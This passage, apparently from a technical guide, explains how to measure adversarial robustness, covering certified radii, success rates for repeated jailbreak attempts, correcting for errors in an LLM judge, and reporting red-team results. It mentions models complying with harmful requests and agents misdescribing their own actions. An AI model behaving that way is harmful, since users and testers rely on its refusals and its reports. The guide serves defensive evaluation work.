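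- It shows that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, so a tester should count only correct answers when reporting certified accuracy.
- It may hold for a shorter distance than the system really withstands.
- This version covers Euclidean length. Turning it into a guarantee for the 8/255 rule on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, that would take about four trillion copies with the same answer.

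More noise helps with the last problem. With σ = 1, a radius of 1.74 needs a p₁ of only 0.96, but that much noise degrades the image so badly that few classifiers can reach 0.96.

Models whose robustness can be proved by other methods also tend to be less accurate. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. The top model on the leaderboard scores 73.71% under attack, but nobody has proved that a stronger attack couldn't lower that figure.

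### Testing language models

With a language model, the tester has to judge the reply the model writes. Searching for stock refusal phrases isn't enough, because a reply may open with an apology and then comply, or open with agreement and then provide nothing useful. If the model can take actions, the tester should check what it did, such as whether it sent the message or deleted the file, because the model's description of its actions may be wrong.

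The same request can also get a different reply each time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time. An average over many requests can hide this effect of repeated attempts. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of complying with each of 100 harmful requests, while another always complies with one of them and never with the other 99. If the tester tries each request once, the expected success rate is 1% for both models. After a hundred attempts at each request, an attacker should expect to have succeeded at least once on about 63 requests with the first model, but on only one with the second.

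The tester should report the attack's success rate per attempt and per request, along with the number of attempts. A low rate per attempt is reassuring only if something stops the attacker from trying again.

Another language model often does the judging, because people can't read millions of replies, and its mistakes can swamp a low rate. Suppose an attack really succeeds 2% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also flags 5% of the harmless replies. The measured rate is

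0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or more than three times the true one. If people label a sample of replies, the tester can estimate the judge's two error rates and correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

False alarms distort the result much more when an attack can try each request repeatedly. If this judge's false alarms are independent, it will flag at least one of a hundred harmless replies 99.4% of the time, so an attack that makes a hundred attempts per request would appear to succeed on nearly every request. An attack that uses the judge's score to guide its search may also find harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags instead of harmful ones. The simplest remedy is for people to read the replies that decide the result.

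Human attackers can also find weaknesses that automated attacks miss, because they change their approach when something fails. But results like those from the 2025 public red-teaming competition are hard to repeat. Participants differ in skill, they learn from each other, and a model released later faces attackers with more practice. Replaying the successful prompts on a new model is repeatable, but it measures only how well old attacks transfer.

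If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeed, it can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of the same kind is below 1%. This bound doesn't apply to a more skilled team, or to the same team with another week.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a robustness figure only if the tester also gives:

- the threat model, including the limit and how the tester measured the size of a change
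- the definition of failure and the treatment of rejected inputs
- ordinary accuracy, and that of a comparable undefended model
- the number of inputs, since a robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 inputs, 3 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000
- every attack, with its software version, loss, steps, restarts and total computation
- failures per input across all attacks, and accuracy at several limits
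- the results of the checks on the attack, and what the tester did to adapt it to the defence
- for language models, the number of attempts per request and the judge's error rates
- the altered inputs themselves, so that others can check them with separate code

### What the loss is still good for

The loss is still useful for debugging an attack. If one attack reaches a loss of 2 nats on an image and another reaches 3 within the same perturbation limit, the first certainly did not find the maximum loss, even if neither changed the model's answer. Croce and Hein compared the losses reached by APGD and ordinary PGD on adversarially trained networks. APGD reached a higher loss at every number of steps and usually left a lower robust accuracy.

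Zhang and colleagues also used loss curves to see that a direct attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" was getting stuck. In a test on 32 images, averaging the gradient over more than 100 random draws brought no consistent gain, so they could stop adding draws.

During training, attack loss can help compare checkpoints from one recipe, provided that the attack, the limit and the images stay the same. It responds to small changes that accuracy misses. With 200 held-out images, robust accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, while the loss shifts whenever any of the 200 probabilities does. Bartoldson and colleagues found that their training loss tracked robust accuracy closely under such conditions.

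A rise in attack loss on held-out images is an early sign of robust overfitting, but it can also come from the model becoming more confident in answers that were already wrong. The tester should therefore choose among the best few checkpoints by counting failures under a stronger attack.
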